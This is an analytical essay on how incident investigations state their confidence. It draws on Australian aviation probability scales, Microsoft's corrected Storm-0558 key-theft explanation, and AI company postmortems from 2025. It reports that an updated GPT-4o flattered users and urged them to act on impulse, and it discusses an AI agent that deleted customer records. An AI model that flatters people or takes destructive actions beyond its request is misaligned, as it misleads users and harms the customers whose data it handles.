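| Almost certain | 99% or more | 95–99% | 97% is "almost certain" in the US but "extremely likely" in Australia |
| Very likely | 90% or more | 80–95% | 85% is "very likely" in the US but "likely" in Australia |
| Likely or probable | 66% or more | 55–80% | 60% is "likely" in the US but "more likely than not" in Australia |
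| Roughly even | 33–66% | 45–55% | 35% is "unlikely" in the US but "about as likely as not" in Australia |
| Unlikely | 33% or less | 20–45% | 25% is "unlikely" in both |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less | 5–20% | 15% is "very unlikely" in the US but "unlikely" in Australia |

These differences can change a finding. For example, a US analyst would call a cause that is 60% likely "probable", but it would not meet the Australian standard for a contributing factor.

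Unlike the American bands, the Australian terms also overlap. A claim with a probability of 97% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" on the Australian scale. The ATSB tells investigators that "likely" is usually enough, so readers can't assume the word means less than 90%. This makes it harder to check the bureau's calibration. If 95% of its "likely" claims proved true, the bureau might have been too cautious, or it might have been using the word for claims it was almost sure of.

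The 2008 paper also gives advice on phrases outside the scale. "Not likely" is ambiguous because it could mean "unlikely" or just "less than 66%". Calling something "the most likely explanation" only ranks it against the others. If three explanations have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the most likely one is still probably wrong. The bureau keeps "possible" off its scale because people attach such different numbers to it, and recommends clarifying it, as in "possible though very unlikely".

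The bureau does not use confidence levels. If the evidence is too weak to support any estimate, investigators should write that they could not determine the likelihood, rather than use a word like "unlikely" to express ignorance. Leaving out confidence levels avoids the American confusion between likelihood and confidence, but it loses some information, since two published findings can both be "likely" even though one would be much easier to overturn.

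### When every link is 66% likely

The 66% standard applies to each link in a causal chain, not to the whole chain. In the ATSB's example of a ship that runs aground, the shift roster left the first mate tired, and the tiredness led the mate to make a mistake. If each link is 67% likely, the chance that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%.

A third link connects the mistake to the grounding. If all three links are 66% likely and independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 29%. The roster can still qualify as a contributing factor because it probably led to the tiredness, which is itself a contributing factor. But based on this chain, there is only about a 29% chance that a better roster would have prevented the grounding.

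Multiplying the links' probabilities can be misleading if the links aren't independent. Three links at 66% could have a joint probability as high as 66%, if they all hold or fail together, or as low as zero, if they tend to exclude one another. A factor may also act by more than one route. Suppose the roster may also have contributed to the grounding by leaving the ship without a lookout, and this separate chain also has a 29% chance of holding. If the two chains are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%.

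The probability of the whole chain falls much less when each link is more likely. Three independent links at 90% each give a chain that is about 73% likely. For the whole chain to reach 66%, each link would have to be about 87% likely.

The bureau knows about this effect and accepts it. Courts usually ask whether a factor led to the accident itself, which the ATSB calls the "relative-to-occurrence" approach. The bureau prefers its "link-by-link" approach because the most useful findings are often the hardest to connect to one particular accident. Finding a bad roster, for example, is more useful than finding the mate's one-time mistake because the roster can tire many crews. Under an older rule, which investigators took to require near certainty, findings were mostly about technical faults and pilots' actions. Investigators also tended to stop looking sooner because they had little prospect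 of proving any causes further back.

According to the paper, investigators may only be able to say of a remote factor that the accident "may" not have happened without it. The paper quotes Andrew Hopkins, who has analysed several industrial disasters, as calling such factors "causes only in a relatively weak sense". To avoid tracing causes back indefinitely, investigators generally stop when they reach problems that no organisation could practicably fix.

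This is a reasonable trade-off for preventing accidents but a poor basis for holding someone responsible, because "the company's rushed testing contributed to the deletion" sounds much stronger than a 29% chance that slower testing would have prevented it. An AI incident report that traces a failure to a management decision should therefore give the likelihood of each link and a rough figure for the whole chain.

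### From evidence to findings at Lockhart River

On 7 May 2005 a Metro 23, a small passenger aircraft, flew into terrain about 11 kilometres north-west of the aerodrome at Lockhart River in Queensland. The investigation of this fatal accident was one of the first to use the new framework.

The ATSB did not list poor cooperation between the pilots as a contributing factor, though it acknowledges that many experts may have thought it likely. There was no cockpit voice recording, so investigators had little evidence of how the crew had cooperated on that flight, and they decided they could not support a probability above 66%. The bureau doesn't allow such findings to rest only on how often a type of factor plays a part in similar accidents. Under the same rule, the shop could not blame a misreading just because agents often misread requests.

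The investigators did find that several of the crew's actions had contributed to the accident, and worked backwards from these. They linked the actions to the crew's working conditions and to the operator's safeguards, such as training and procedures, and then to problems in how the operator managed safety. Finally they looked at why the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), the national regulator, had not detected those problems, and concluded that limitations in the design of its oversight processes had contributed. The final report, published in April 2007, charted the whole network of links, with dashed lines for those that were possible but not probable.

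On the day of publication, CASA's chief executive rejected the idea that CASA had "caused the errors on the flight deck". The bureau had found that CASA failed to detect the operator's problems, a failure several causal steps removed from the cockpit, but it had not claimed that CASA caused the errors there.

The missing recording also shows that the causes investigators list can depend on which evidence survives. Oversight and training leave documents, but a conversation between pilots is lost unless it is recorded. Investigators can therefore prove organisational failings more easily than failings in the cockpit, even when both played a part. AI incident reports could have a similar bias, since an agent's permissions are easier to check than its reasons for acting.

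### Is 66% the wrong standard?

The coroner who examined the Lockhart River accident praised the bureau's work, but objected that human behaviour can't be judged as precisely as 66% implies. The ATSB replied that the number was only a guide to the meaning of "probable", which lies somewhere between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Any other standard, including the 50% that civil courts use, requires a similar judgment. The bureau had first set the threshold at 75%, then lowered it after the IPCC's definition became prominent in 2007, and considered the practical difference minimal. This is a good answer to the coroner, but it also means that the 29% for a three-link chain shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

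People can apply a standard inconsistently if it has no number. The 2008 paper cites a study of the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose reports give a "probable cause". According to that study, the more severe and publicly visible an accident was, the more certainty people demanded before calling a cause "probable".

CASA argued that 66% was too low to identify the causes of an accident reliably. The bureau answered that it wasn't determining causes in the legal sense, and that a much higher standard would leave few contributing factors to learn from. CASA had an interest in the matter, since the report criticised its oversight. Rosenkrans (2008) notes in *Defensible Analysis* that two independent assessments, one of them the coroner's, found most of the criticism of the framework unwarranted.

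The coroner also saw no good reason to require the same level of certainty for every finding. Australian courts require stronger evidence for more serious allegations. The bureau does something similar in extreme cases such as sabotage, but it argues that doing so routinely would distort its statistics. If two pilots made the same mistake but only one flight ended in deaths, requiring stronger evidence for the fatal case would make the mistake appear less often in the records of fatal accidents than it should. Australian law also keeps the bureau's reports out of civil and criminal proceedings, which limits the harm a wrong finding can do to the people involved.

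CASA's most convincing objection was that the findings would be hard to communicate. It later agreed that the link-by-link approach was better for prevention, but doubted that anyone could explain such a complex account in a one-page media release, let alone a few seconds of radio. The bureau promised to state in its reports that a contributing factor is not the same as a legal cause, but the response of CASA's chief executive to the Lockhart River report suggests that misunderstandings are hard to avoid.

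### Forecasting the next accident

In 2013 the Senate committee recommended that the bureau stop "forecasting the probability of future events" and concentrate on what had allowed the accident under investigation to happen. The committee was objecting to the bureau's ratings of continuing safety problems, not to the 66% standard. Once investigators have identified such a problem, the bureau estimates how often it could lead to an accident, from about once a year to once in a thousand years, and how bad the accident would be.

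The committee was looking into the 2009 ditching of an air ambulance near Norfolk Island. It calculated that under the bureau's table, the consequences would have rated no worse than "moderate" even if all six people on board had died. It also noted that the bureau had at first classified the lack of clear guidance on fuel and weather decisions as a critical problem, but later downgraded it to minor. CASA had told the bureau that the existing rules were sufficient, but had not passed on an internal survey in which its flight inspectors disagreed about whether the rules required the pilot to divert.

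Martin Dolan, the bureau's chief commissioner, told the Parliament of Australia committee that investigators use the table to rate future risk, not to assess evidence about the past. The Australian Government, in *Committee Report into Aviation Accident Investigations* (2014), accepted the recommendation in principle, but said that investigators already establish the facts and contributing factors before they consider future risk. The bureau still rates risk in some form, since its current definition of a "safety issue" includes only problems above a set level of risk.

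Dolan's distinction is sound, and incident reports need it too. The chance of another deletion at the shop depends on how many ambiguous requests it receives and whether its fix works, and the logs from 3 March can't show either. The committee still had a point about forecasts. Other companies know their own operations better than the bureau does, so they can judge their own risk if the report explains what went wrong.

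Companies could easily adopt another of the committee's recommendations, which was that the bureau document the lines of inquiry investigators had explored and dropped, with reasons. The government agreed, saying investigators already had to record these internally and the bureau was working on publishing them more explicitly. If the shop did the same, readers of its report could see whether anyone had considered the lookup tool and why they had ruled it out.

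The bureau asked its Canadian counterpart to review its methods. The ATSB (2014) welcomed the review's finding that both agencies' methods met or exceeded international best practice, along with its 14 recommendations. The Canadians were inclined to approve of the methods, since the bureau had modelled its three kinds of finding on theirs. But according to the trade publication World of Aviation, they found lapses in how investigators had applied the method in the Norfolk Island investigation, including in how they collected facts.

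## Blameless postmortems and Microsoft's stolen signing key

Software companies usually investigate their own failures, so they lack the independence of Australia's accident investigators. Many write blameless postmortems, promising not to punish the people involved so that they will give honest accounts. This helps preserve evidence, but Google's widely known template has no place to state how sure anyone is about the cause. In 2023 Microsoft published a detailed explanation of how intruders got one of its signing keys. Microsoft had no evidence for a central claim in the explanation, but left it uncorrected for six months.

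### What a blameless postmortem contains

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on keeping large online services running, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions. Google expects one after any loss of data, among other triggers. By that rule, the online shop whose AI agent deleted 4,180 customer records would have to write one.

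A blameless postmortem starts from the assumption that everyone involved in the incident meant well and did the right thing given what they knew. Google traces the idea to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill people.

John Allspaw, then an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the reasoning in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap. Engineers who expect punishment have a reason to leave out details. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, faults stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. Etsy therefore let engineers describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and what they assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw thought the engineers were still accountable, because Etsy relied on them to help prevent a repeat.

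This list already separates observations from assumptions. Suppose an engineer at the shop says, "I saw one delete command in the log, and I assumed the lookup tool was working." The postmortem's writer can check the first statement against the log and mark the second as an open question. An engineer who feared for their job might never mention the assumption.

The claim that blame suppresses information is plausible, but Google and Allspaw support it with experience rather than measurements. Google is confident that its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures. A chapter in its companion workbook, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, gives an example. A maintenance program erased the disks of a whole class of servers worldwide within minutes. Three years later, a similar incident did much less damage, thanks to the fixes listed in the first postmortem. This is good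 evidence that the fixes worked, but it doesn't show that a postmortem that blamed people would have produced worse fixes.

### A template with no place for doubt

Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented outage in which a search service for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes after somebody discovers a new sonnet. The template has fields for the status, summary, impact, root causes, trigger, resolution, detection, action items, lessons, timeline and supporting information. It has no field for confidence, alternative explanations or open questions. The status, "Complete, action items in progress", shows how much of the work is done but not how well anyone understands the cause.

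The cause in this example is well supported. At 15:18 an engineer finds log entries that point to a resource leak, then confirms in the code that the leak occurs when people search for a word that isn't in Shakespeare's works. This evidence appears in the timeline and the lessons but not in the root cause field, so someone who reads only that field can't tell whether the engineer confirmed the cause or guessed it.

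Google is more open about uncertainty in an outage's damage than in its causes. Its example postmortem gives an "estimated" 1.21 billion lost queries, and the workbook recommends an informed estimate of an outage's size over no figure at all. The workbook has no similar advice about causes. Google calls a postmortem "a factual artifact" that should be free from personal judgments, and praises one whose conclusions all rest on facts and link to the data behind them.

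The links are an excellent idea, and more companies should copy them. The ban on judgments is riskier, because a writer who has only a probable cause may leave it out or present it as fact. Google is mainly warning against insults such as "careless ignorance", so it could allow clearly labelled inferences without defeating the ban's purpose.

Senior engineers at Google review draft postmortems, and one question suggested for them is "Was the root cause sufficiently deep?" They should also ask how the writers know the cause is correct, because a shallow cause confirmed in the logs can be more useful than a deep one that nobody has checked.

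### One root cause or several

Google recommends the "5 Whys" in a footnote to the root cause field. Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* credits the technique to Toyota's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, who in the 1930s would ask why a problem had happened, then why that had happened, and so on, usually reaching a root cause by the fifth answer.

Allspaw's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012) criticised the search for a single cause. As its title indicates, the alternative view is that a failure needs several conditions at once, none of which is enough alone. In *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (Kitchen Soap, 2014), he criticised the Five Whys technique itself.

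In Google's disk erasure, for example, the maintenance program had failed partway through removing one rack of servers, so engineers ran it again. The second run looked up the rack's active machines and got an empty list, because the first run had already processed them. The software then treated the empty list as "no filter" and selected every machine of that type. The limits on how many machines it could take offline at once were too weak to stop it. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the outage would not have happened or would have been much smaller, so calling one of them "the" root cause would be arbitrary.

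Allspaw also warns that people looking for a single cause tend to pick a human action. Filling in the root cause field can therefore lead them to blame someone, even at a company that has officially given up blame.

Repeatedly asking why can also hide uncertainty. Suppose two engineers at the shop ask why the agent deleted the records. One says the agent misread the customer's message, keeps asking why, and concludes that the instructions were unclear. The other says the lookup tool returned the wrong accounts and traces the error to an untested update. Both explanations look complete, and the method doesn't prompt either engineer to record the alternative.

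The usual reply is that engineers need something definite to fix. Allspaw acknowledges that a single root cause is appealing because it identifies the bug to repair. A finding that "several conditions interacted" doesn't give anyone a task. Google considers a postmortem without action items ineffective, and wants each item to have an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a verifiable result, such as a new alert for when too many machines go offline. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) is entirely about these follow-up actions.

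This is a good argument for naming targets, but the shop can name several without being certain about them. It can also turn its uncertainty into an action item, such as "Find the list of accounts the tool returned at 14:02, or confirm that nobody kept it." Somebody can own that task, and everyone can tell when it is done. However, completing the list of repairs doesn't prove that the team found the cause.

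### Microsoft explains the theft

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use such keys to certify that a login is genuine, so customers wanted to know how the group got one.

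Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published on 6 September, gave an account of how the key was stolen. According to the post, a system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the crashed program. Crash dumps shouldn't contain keys, but a timing fault let the key into this one. The dump was then moved from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's ordinary network. The intruders later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment, and probably took the key from there. Microsoft added that its technical investigation "has concluded".

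The Stack, a technology publication, quotes a commentator who thought the post had "reset the bar" for transparency in incident reporting. The post did contain far more detail than companies usually publish about their failures, but the detail also made a theory look like a reconstruction of events.

The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to examine the intrusion. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump. This finding is very well supported, because Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had found no crash dump containing the key.

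The board also learned that Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft. One was that an insider stole the key during its creation, and another was that an adversary had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Microsoft was still investigating the hypotheses nine months after discovering the intrusion, but the September post discussed only the crash dump.

### The hedge and the error

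On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction above the original text. The table compares the two versions.

| Step | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The key was in a crash dump | "a race condition allowed the key to be present in the crash dump" | "we have not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material" |
| The dump left the secure network | It "was subsequently moved" to the debugging environment | Moving dumps was not prohibited at the time, "and thus could have happened" |
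| The intruders took the key from the dump | "this was the most probable mechanism by which the actor acquired the key" | The "leading hypothesis" is that they reached key material in the debugging environment |

Microsoft hedged only the last step, the theft itself. It explained that it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies, and called the crash dump the "most probable mechanism". The error was in the first step, the claim that the dump contained the key. Microsoft stated this without a hedge and repeated it later in the post, for example by referring to the dump "which incorrectly contained the key".

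The hedge may have made the first step more convincing, because a company that admits to missing logs seems careful. The Stack later pointed out that the caveat suggested Microsoft lacked evidence only of the theft itself. SecurityWeek's coverage of the original post quoted the claim that the dump contained the key, then called the missing logs "a stunning twist".

A hedge on one step of an explanation doesn't cover the steps before it. Suppose Microsoft's investigators had thought that if the key was in the debugging environment, there was an 80% chance that the intruders took it from there. Readers who accept the earlier steps as facts would give the whole explanation 80%. But if there was only a 40% chance that a dump ever contained the key, and a 75% chance that such a dump would have been moved to the debugging environment, the whole explanation would have a probability of 0.4 × 0.75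 × 0.8, or 24%. The numbers are invented, but any real doubt about the first step would also have lowered the total. A writer should either hedge each uncertain step or give a likelihood for the whole explanation.

"Most probable" also only ranks an explanation above its rivals, and the best of 46 hypotheses may still be unlikely.

The phrase "this issue has been corrected" may have misled customers more than anything else. Microsoft used it three times in its account of how the key escaped, and three of the four improvements it listed dealt with crash dumps or with detecting keys in the debugging environment. These repairs may have been worthwhile, but customers could easily conclude that Microsoft had closed the route the thieves used, when it didn't know what that route was. Microsoft had also misdescribed the timing fault, which, according to the correction, affected whether a dump could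 leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it.

Confidence labels alone might not have prevented this. According to the board, Microsoft had only theorised that the crash dump scenario was technically feasible, and it realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. The writers may have believed in September that somebody had found the dump. If so, they would have labelled the claim a verified fact. Asking who had examined the dump and where it was would have been a better safeguard.

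Once it discovered the error, Microsoft could have published something like this:

> In 2021, Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's account that had access to our debugging environment. The key may have reached that environment in a crash dump, but we have not found a dump that contains it, and we have no logs of the theft. We are still investigating other explanations, so the route the intruders used may still be open. We will update this post by 1 December.

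### Six months without a correction

Microsoft told the board early in the review that the errors in the post were "not material". In November 2023 it acknowledged that the post was inaccurate, but had not decided when to update it. In response to a later written question, it said that describing its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future", and it published the correction a week later.

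The correction is useful in that it is dated, lists each change, and leaves the original text in place for comparison. But it makes the original sound more cautious than it was. Microsoft describes the earlier version as stating that the intruders' access "may have resulted from a crash dump", although the original called this the most probable mechanism and presented the key's presence in the dump as a fact. A correction should quote the sentence it corrects so that readers can see how confident the original claim was.

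Microsoft also began with what had not changed, including its "leading hypothesis" that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors. The board reports, however, that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump theory more probable than the others. Both statements could be true, because the leading hypothesis doesn't specify how the key got out. But many readers would probably think the leading hypothesis was the crash dump theory, stated more vaguely, and the board noted that Microsoft had not recanted that theory.

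Microsoft and the board disagreed about whether the error mattered. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the delay before a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2024. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing, he said his team had told him that the new hypothesis didn't give anyone "useful or actionable information". The board argued that losing a key by unknown means is far more serious than losing it by a known route, because the weakness may still be there. It also thought it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken other keys.

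The board has the better argument. A government department could have used the information to decide which emails to keep on Microsoft's servers, even though customers had nothing to repair, as Smith's team said. Smith conceded later in the hearing that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few".

Any report that states a likelihood needs someone responsible for updating it. "Most probable" reflects the evidence available on a particular day, and it can become false when new evidence arrives or old evidence turns out not to exist. The board recommended that cloud companies state what they don't know as well as what they know, and that they promptly correct significant errors. The word "significant" leaves a loophole, since Microsoft didn't consider its error significant. A stricter rule would require the report to give the date of the next review, the person responsible for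 it, and the findings that would change the conclusion. Google's rules for action items could cover these requirements.

The board also wanted companies to keep logs about a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported in April that its engineering teams were adopting a two-year minimum for security logs. That minimum alone would have been slightly too short in this case, because records of the April 2021 crash were about 26 months old when Microsoft discovered the stolen key in June 2023. The same update refers to methods "that we suspect the actor used", which describes what Microsoft knows much more accurately.

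### Does blamelessness help people admit doubt?

Inside a company, blameless postmortems and explicit confidence levels should support each other. When engineers can safely admit their assumptions, the writer can separate facts from inferences. A mistaken explanation is also easier to withdraw if nobody will be punished for proposing it.

Blameless postmortems assume that everyone had good intentions, which can conflict with stating confidence accurately because the assumption is unverified. It is useful for running a meeting, but Microsoft had to consider whether an insider had stolen the key, and its investigators could not have done that if they took good intentions for granted. Microsoft did investigate the possibility and found no evidence of a malicious insider. A postmortem should therefore make clear whether good faith is a working assumption or a finding. The same applies to AI agents,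 because saying that an agent "was only trying to help" is a claim about its motive, even if the writer means it kindly.

Impersonal language can also hide where a claim came from. Microsoft's sentence about the timing fault blames nobody, as Google would want, but readers can't tell from it whether anyone had seen the key in the dump. "Two engineers opened the dump and found the key" would also blame nobody, and the writers would have noticed that they couldn't truthfully write it.

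The biggest limitation of blameless practice is that it protects engineers from their managers but not the company from customers, regulators or courts. Microsoft's investigators apparently found the error soon after publication, so candour inside the company may have worked quite well, but Microsoft was then slow to admit the error in public.

The board blamed Microsoft, calling its security culture inadequate and listing the late correction among its seven reasons. By Allspaw's logic, such criticism could teach companies to publish less, depending on what the critics punish. In TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach*, Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, who has written many crisis announcements, said that Microsoft may have believed the post when it came out, but that failing to update it was "careless at best and negligent at worst". Companies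 will have a good reason to publish their doubts early if customers and regulators forgive a clearly labelled theory that proves wrong, but not a known error that stays online.

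## Three AI company reports from 2025

In 2025 OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic explained why its model Claude had been giving worse answers, and later accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude for espionage. Both companies hedged some claims and not others, but their wording didn't reliably show which claims they had checked. The strongest public evidence for any of their explanations was a short program that reproduced one of the faults.

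### OpenAI explains the flattery twice

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

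Within days of the incident, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a single cause for it. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and that "as a result" the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It stated this as fact and described no test of it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, a score used in training to make high-scoring responses more likely. One change had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had "likely" amplified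 the problem.

Less than a week later, OpenAI described the cause it had given in April as one of several possible contributing factors. The hedges suited a post published four days after the rollback began. But OpenAI didn't hedge one important claim, that the main signal "had been holding sycophancy in check". If that signal had never done much to restrain flattery, weakening it wouldn't explain the change. Microsoft made a similar mistake in its account of the stolen signing key, where it hedged its explanation of the theft but not of the step before it.

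OpenAI introduced the May post as a "deeper dive" and didn't mention that its explanation had changed. US intelligence analysts would have had to explain the change. The difference mattered because the April post had named a single cause and promised to fix it by revising how OpenAI used feedback, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If several changes were to blame, a different combination could cause the same problem in a later update even after that fix.

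Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the April post "relatively thin" and compared the May post to a good outage postmortem. The May post contains far more detail, but most of it is about how OpenAI trains and tests its models in general.

### Evidence about the separate training changes

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering one 2.5 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid response leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2.5, or 1.1 points. Now suppose three training changes each move 10 percentage points of weight from the main signal to users' ratings. After any one change, the candid response still leads by 0.65 points, and after any two, by 0.2. After all three, the flattering response leads by 0.25.

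In this example, each change looks harmless on its own, and leaving out any one of them would have prevented the problem. OpenAI could test whether its real update worked like this by training versions of the model that each leave out one change, then measuring sycophancy in all of them. Three changes would require four versions, including the full update, or eight to test every combination. The May post reports no such comparison, and since OpenAI listed the three changes "among others", readers can't tell how many versions it would need.

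OpenAI wrote that the changes "had looked beneficial individually", and that it usually tests adjustments separately before combining them. But it also admitted that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so a change could have looked beneficial while making the model more sycophantic on its own. The new signal from users' ratings might have caused the whole problem by itself, in which case the simple explanation from April would be closer to the truth than the careful one from May.

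In the post, OpenAI also reported that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence "that it broadly increases it". OpenAI didn't describe how it had looked for a broad increase, so not finding one is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

There is much better evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic. Users noticed the change after the release, and OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. OpenAI's account of its own decisions is also fairly credible, because it was embarrassing. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because its evaluations looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. OpenAI said the decision to launch was "the wrong call". Outsiders can't inspect the testers'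 notes, but OpenAI had little reason to invent them.

### How many requests Anthropic's faults affected

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude's answers had got worse. On 9 September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status-page notices, that a bug had degraded "a small percentage" of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model. Eight days later, it published a postmortem of three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one of these faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour, on 31 August.

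Both figures can be true. This fault sent some requests to servers meant for a version of the model that handles very long documents. Educative's *What went wrong with Claude?* (2025) puts the share of misrouted requests at about 0.8% in early August. The share rose sharply after 29 August, when Anthropic adjusted its load balancer, the software that distributes requests among servers. "A small percentage" describes most of August fairly well, but it would have misled someone using Claude on 31 August.

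The share of requests affected also differs from the share of people affected. If 0.8% of conversations go to the wrong servers, someone who starts 20 conversations has about a 15% chance of at least one bad one, assuming the conversations are independent. Because a conversation often stayed on the server where it began, the people affected could get a series of poor answers while everyone else noticed nothing. A report that gives a percentage should therefore state what it is a percentage of and what period it covers.

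Anthropic's dated notices showed how the company's knowledge grew, which its final postmortem could not do. On 9 September Anthropic knew of two faults and wrote that it was still looking into complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. By 17 September it knew of three faults.

However, Anthropic used "resolved" too early in its notices. It applied the word to the routing fault on 9 September, but according to Educative, the fix did not reach all platforms until mid-September. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, found that declining performance was the theme that grew most after the release of Claude 4.1. One user complained that Anthropic had closed its incidents while the poor answers continued. Neither the user's post nor the closing of the incidents is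 enough to establish whether any faults remained.

### Why the tests stayed quiet

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still reach the right answer.

A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect from an average score. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 70% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. Even at 16%, it falls by only 1.6 points, while the score on a 1,000-question test typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance. The accuracy figures are invented, but they show why normal test scores were weak evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI's problem in April was different because it had no test for the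 behaviour that went wrong.

Anthropic's engineers also had trouble examining the bad answers. The company's privacy rules limit when they can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users but removes evidence that engineers need to reproduce a fault. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the team could identify the causes only after numerous user complaints.

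### Reproducing a fault and dating it

The three faults overlapped in late August, and their causes have different kinds of public support.

| Fault | What went wrong | Main public evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Requests went to servers set up for long documents | Share of misrouted requests, and a rise after the change on 29 August |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on some servers gave unsuitable words high probabilities | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, starting with a change on 25 August |
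| Compiler | A software bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the choices | Code that reproduces the error |

Anthropic's case is strongest for the compiler bug. Claude writes by ranking possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choosing among the most likely. Anthropic had begun using a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, sometimes caused this method to drop the most likely token. Whether the error occurred depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together.

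Anthropic published code that triggers the error, so people with the right chips and the affected software could check it without trusting the company. A list of the most likely tokens must include the most likely one, so one clear failure proves the bug exists. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes tests built from that requirement alone, without Anthropic's code. These tests give a second way to check the claim, though they were not an independent discovery, because Theorem Labs already knew which bug it was looking for.

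Mike Hearn complained on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic's code only prints its results, so it is a demonstration rather than a test that would automatically catch the bug if it returned. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's prevention work, but readers need only a demonstration to check the cause. Roune, who led the software for an earlier generation of TPUs at Google, accepts Anthropic's diagnosis and calls such intermittent errors the worst kind of bug because they can escape testing and go unnoticed for a long time. His experience makes the diagnosis more credible, but he was commenting on Anthropic's report and doesn't describe rerunning the code.

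The code reproduces the bug, which shows that the bug existed but not how much damage it did. Australian accident investigators test for these separately, as existence and influence. To measure influence, Anthropic would have to run typical requests with both the faulty method and the exact one, then compare the answers. According to InfoQ, the fault affected the model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, but that doesn't show how many answers it spoiled.

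Timing is weaker evidence, especially at a company that changes its systems often. Suppose engineers make 20 changes on random days in a 30-day month, and complaints jump on one day that month for an unrelated reason. The chance that at least one change falls on the same day, and so could be wrongly blamed, is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49%. In late August there were also several real faults, any of which could have caused a jump in complaints.

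Anthropic had evidence beyond timing for the routing fault, because it could count the requests sent to the wrong servers. That count could be a verified fact. The claim that these servers gave worse answers is an inference until somebody tests this by sending the same requests to both kinds of server. For the corrupted output, the strange characters are a useful clue because few other faults would produce them. The case would be stronger if they also stopped when Anthropic reversed the change.

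Engineers who work on this kind of software already rely heavily on reproduction. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. All the errors made the output worse without producing an error message. The most common ways to find the cause were writing a minimal reproduction and switching settings on and off, each used in over 60% of cases. In about half the cases, the developers compared the results with those of another program they trusted.

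It was hard to tell the cause from the symptoms. About 44% of the errors showed up as lower accuracy, but their causes were spread across the whole system, from the code that manages requests to rounding errors in the arithmetic. One error cut a model's accuracy on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it. This is a reason to be suspicious of an account that moves straight from "answers got worse" to a particular cause.

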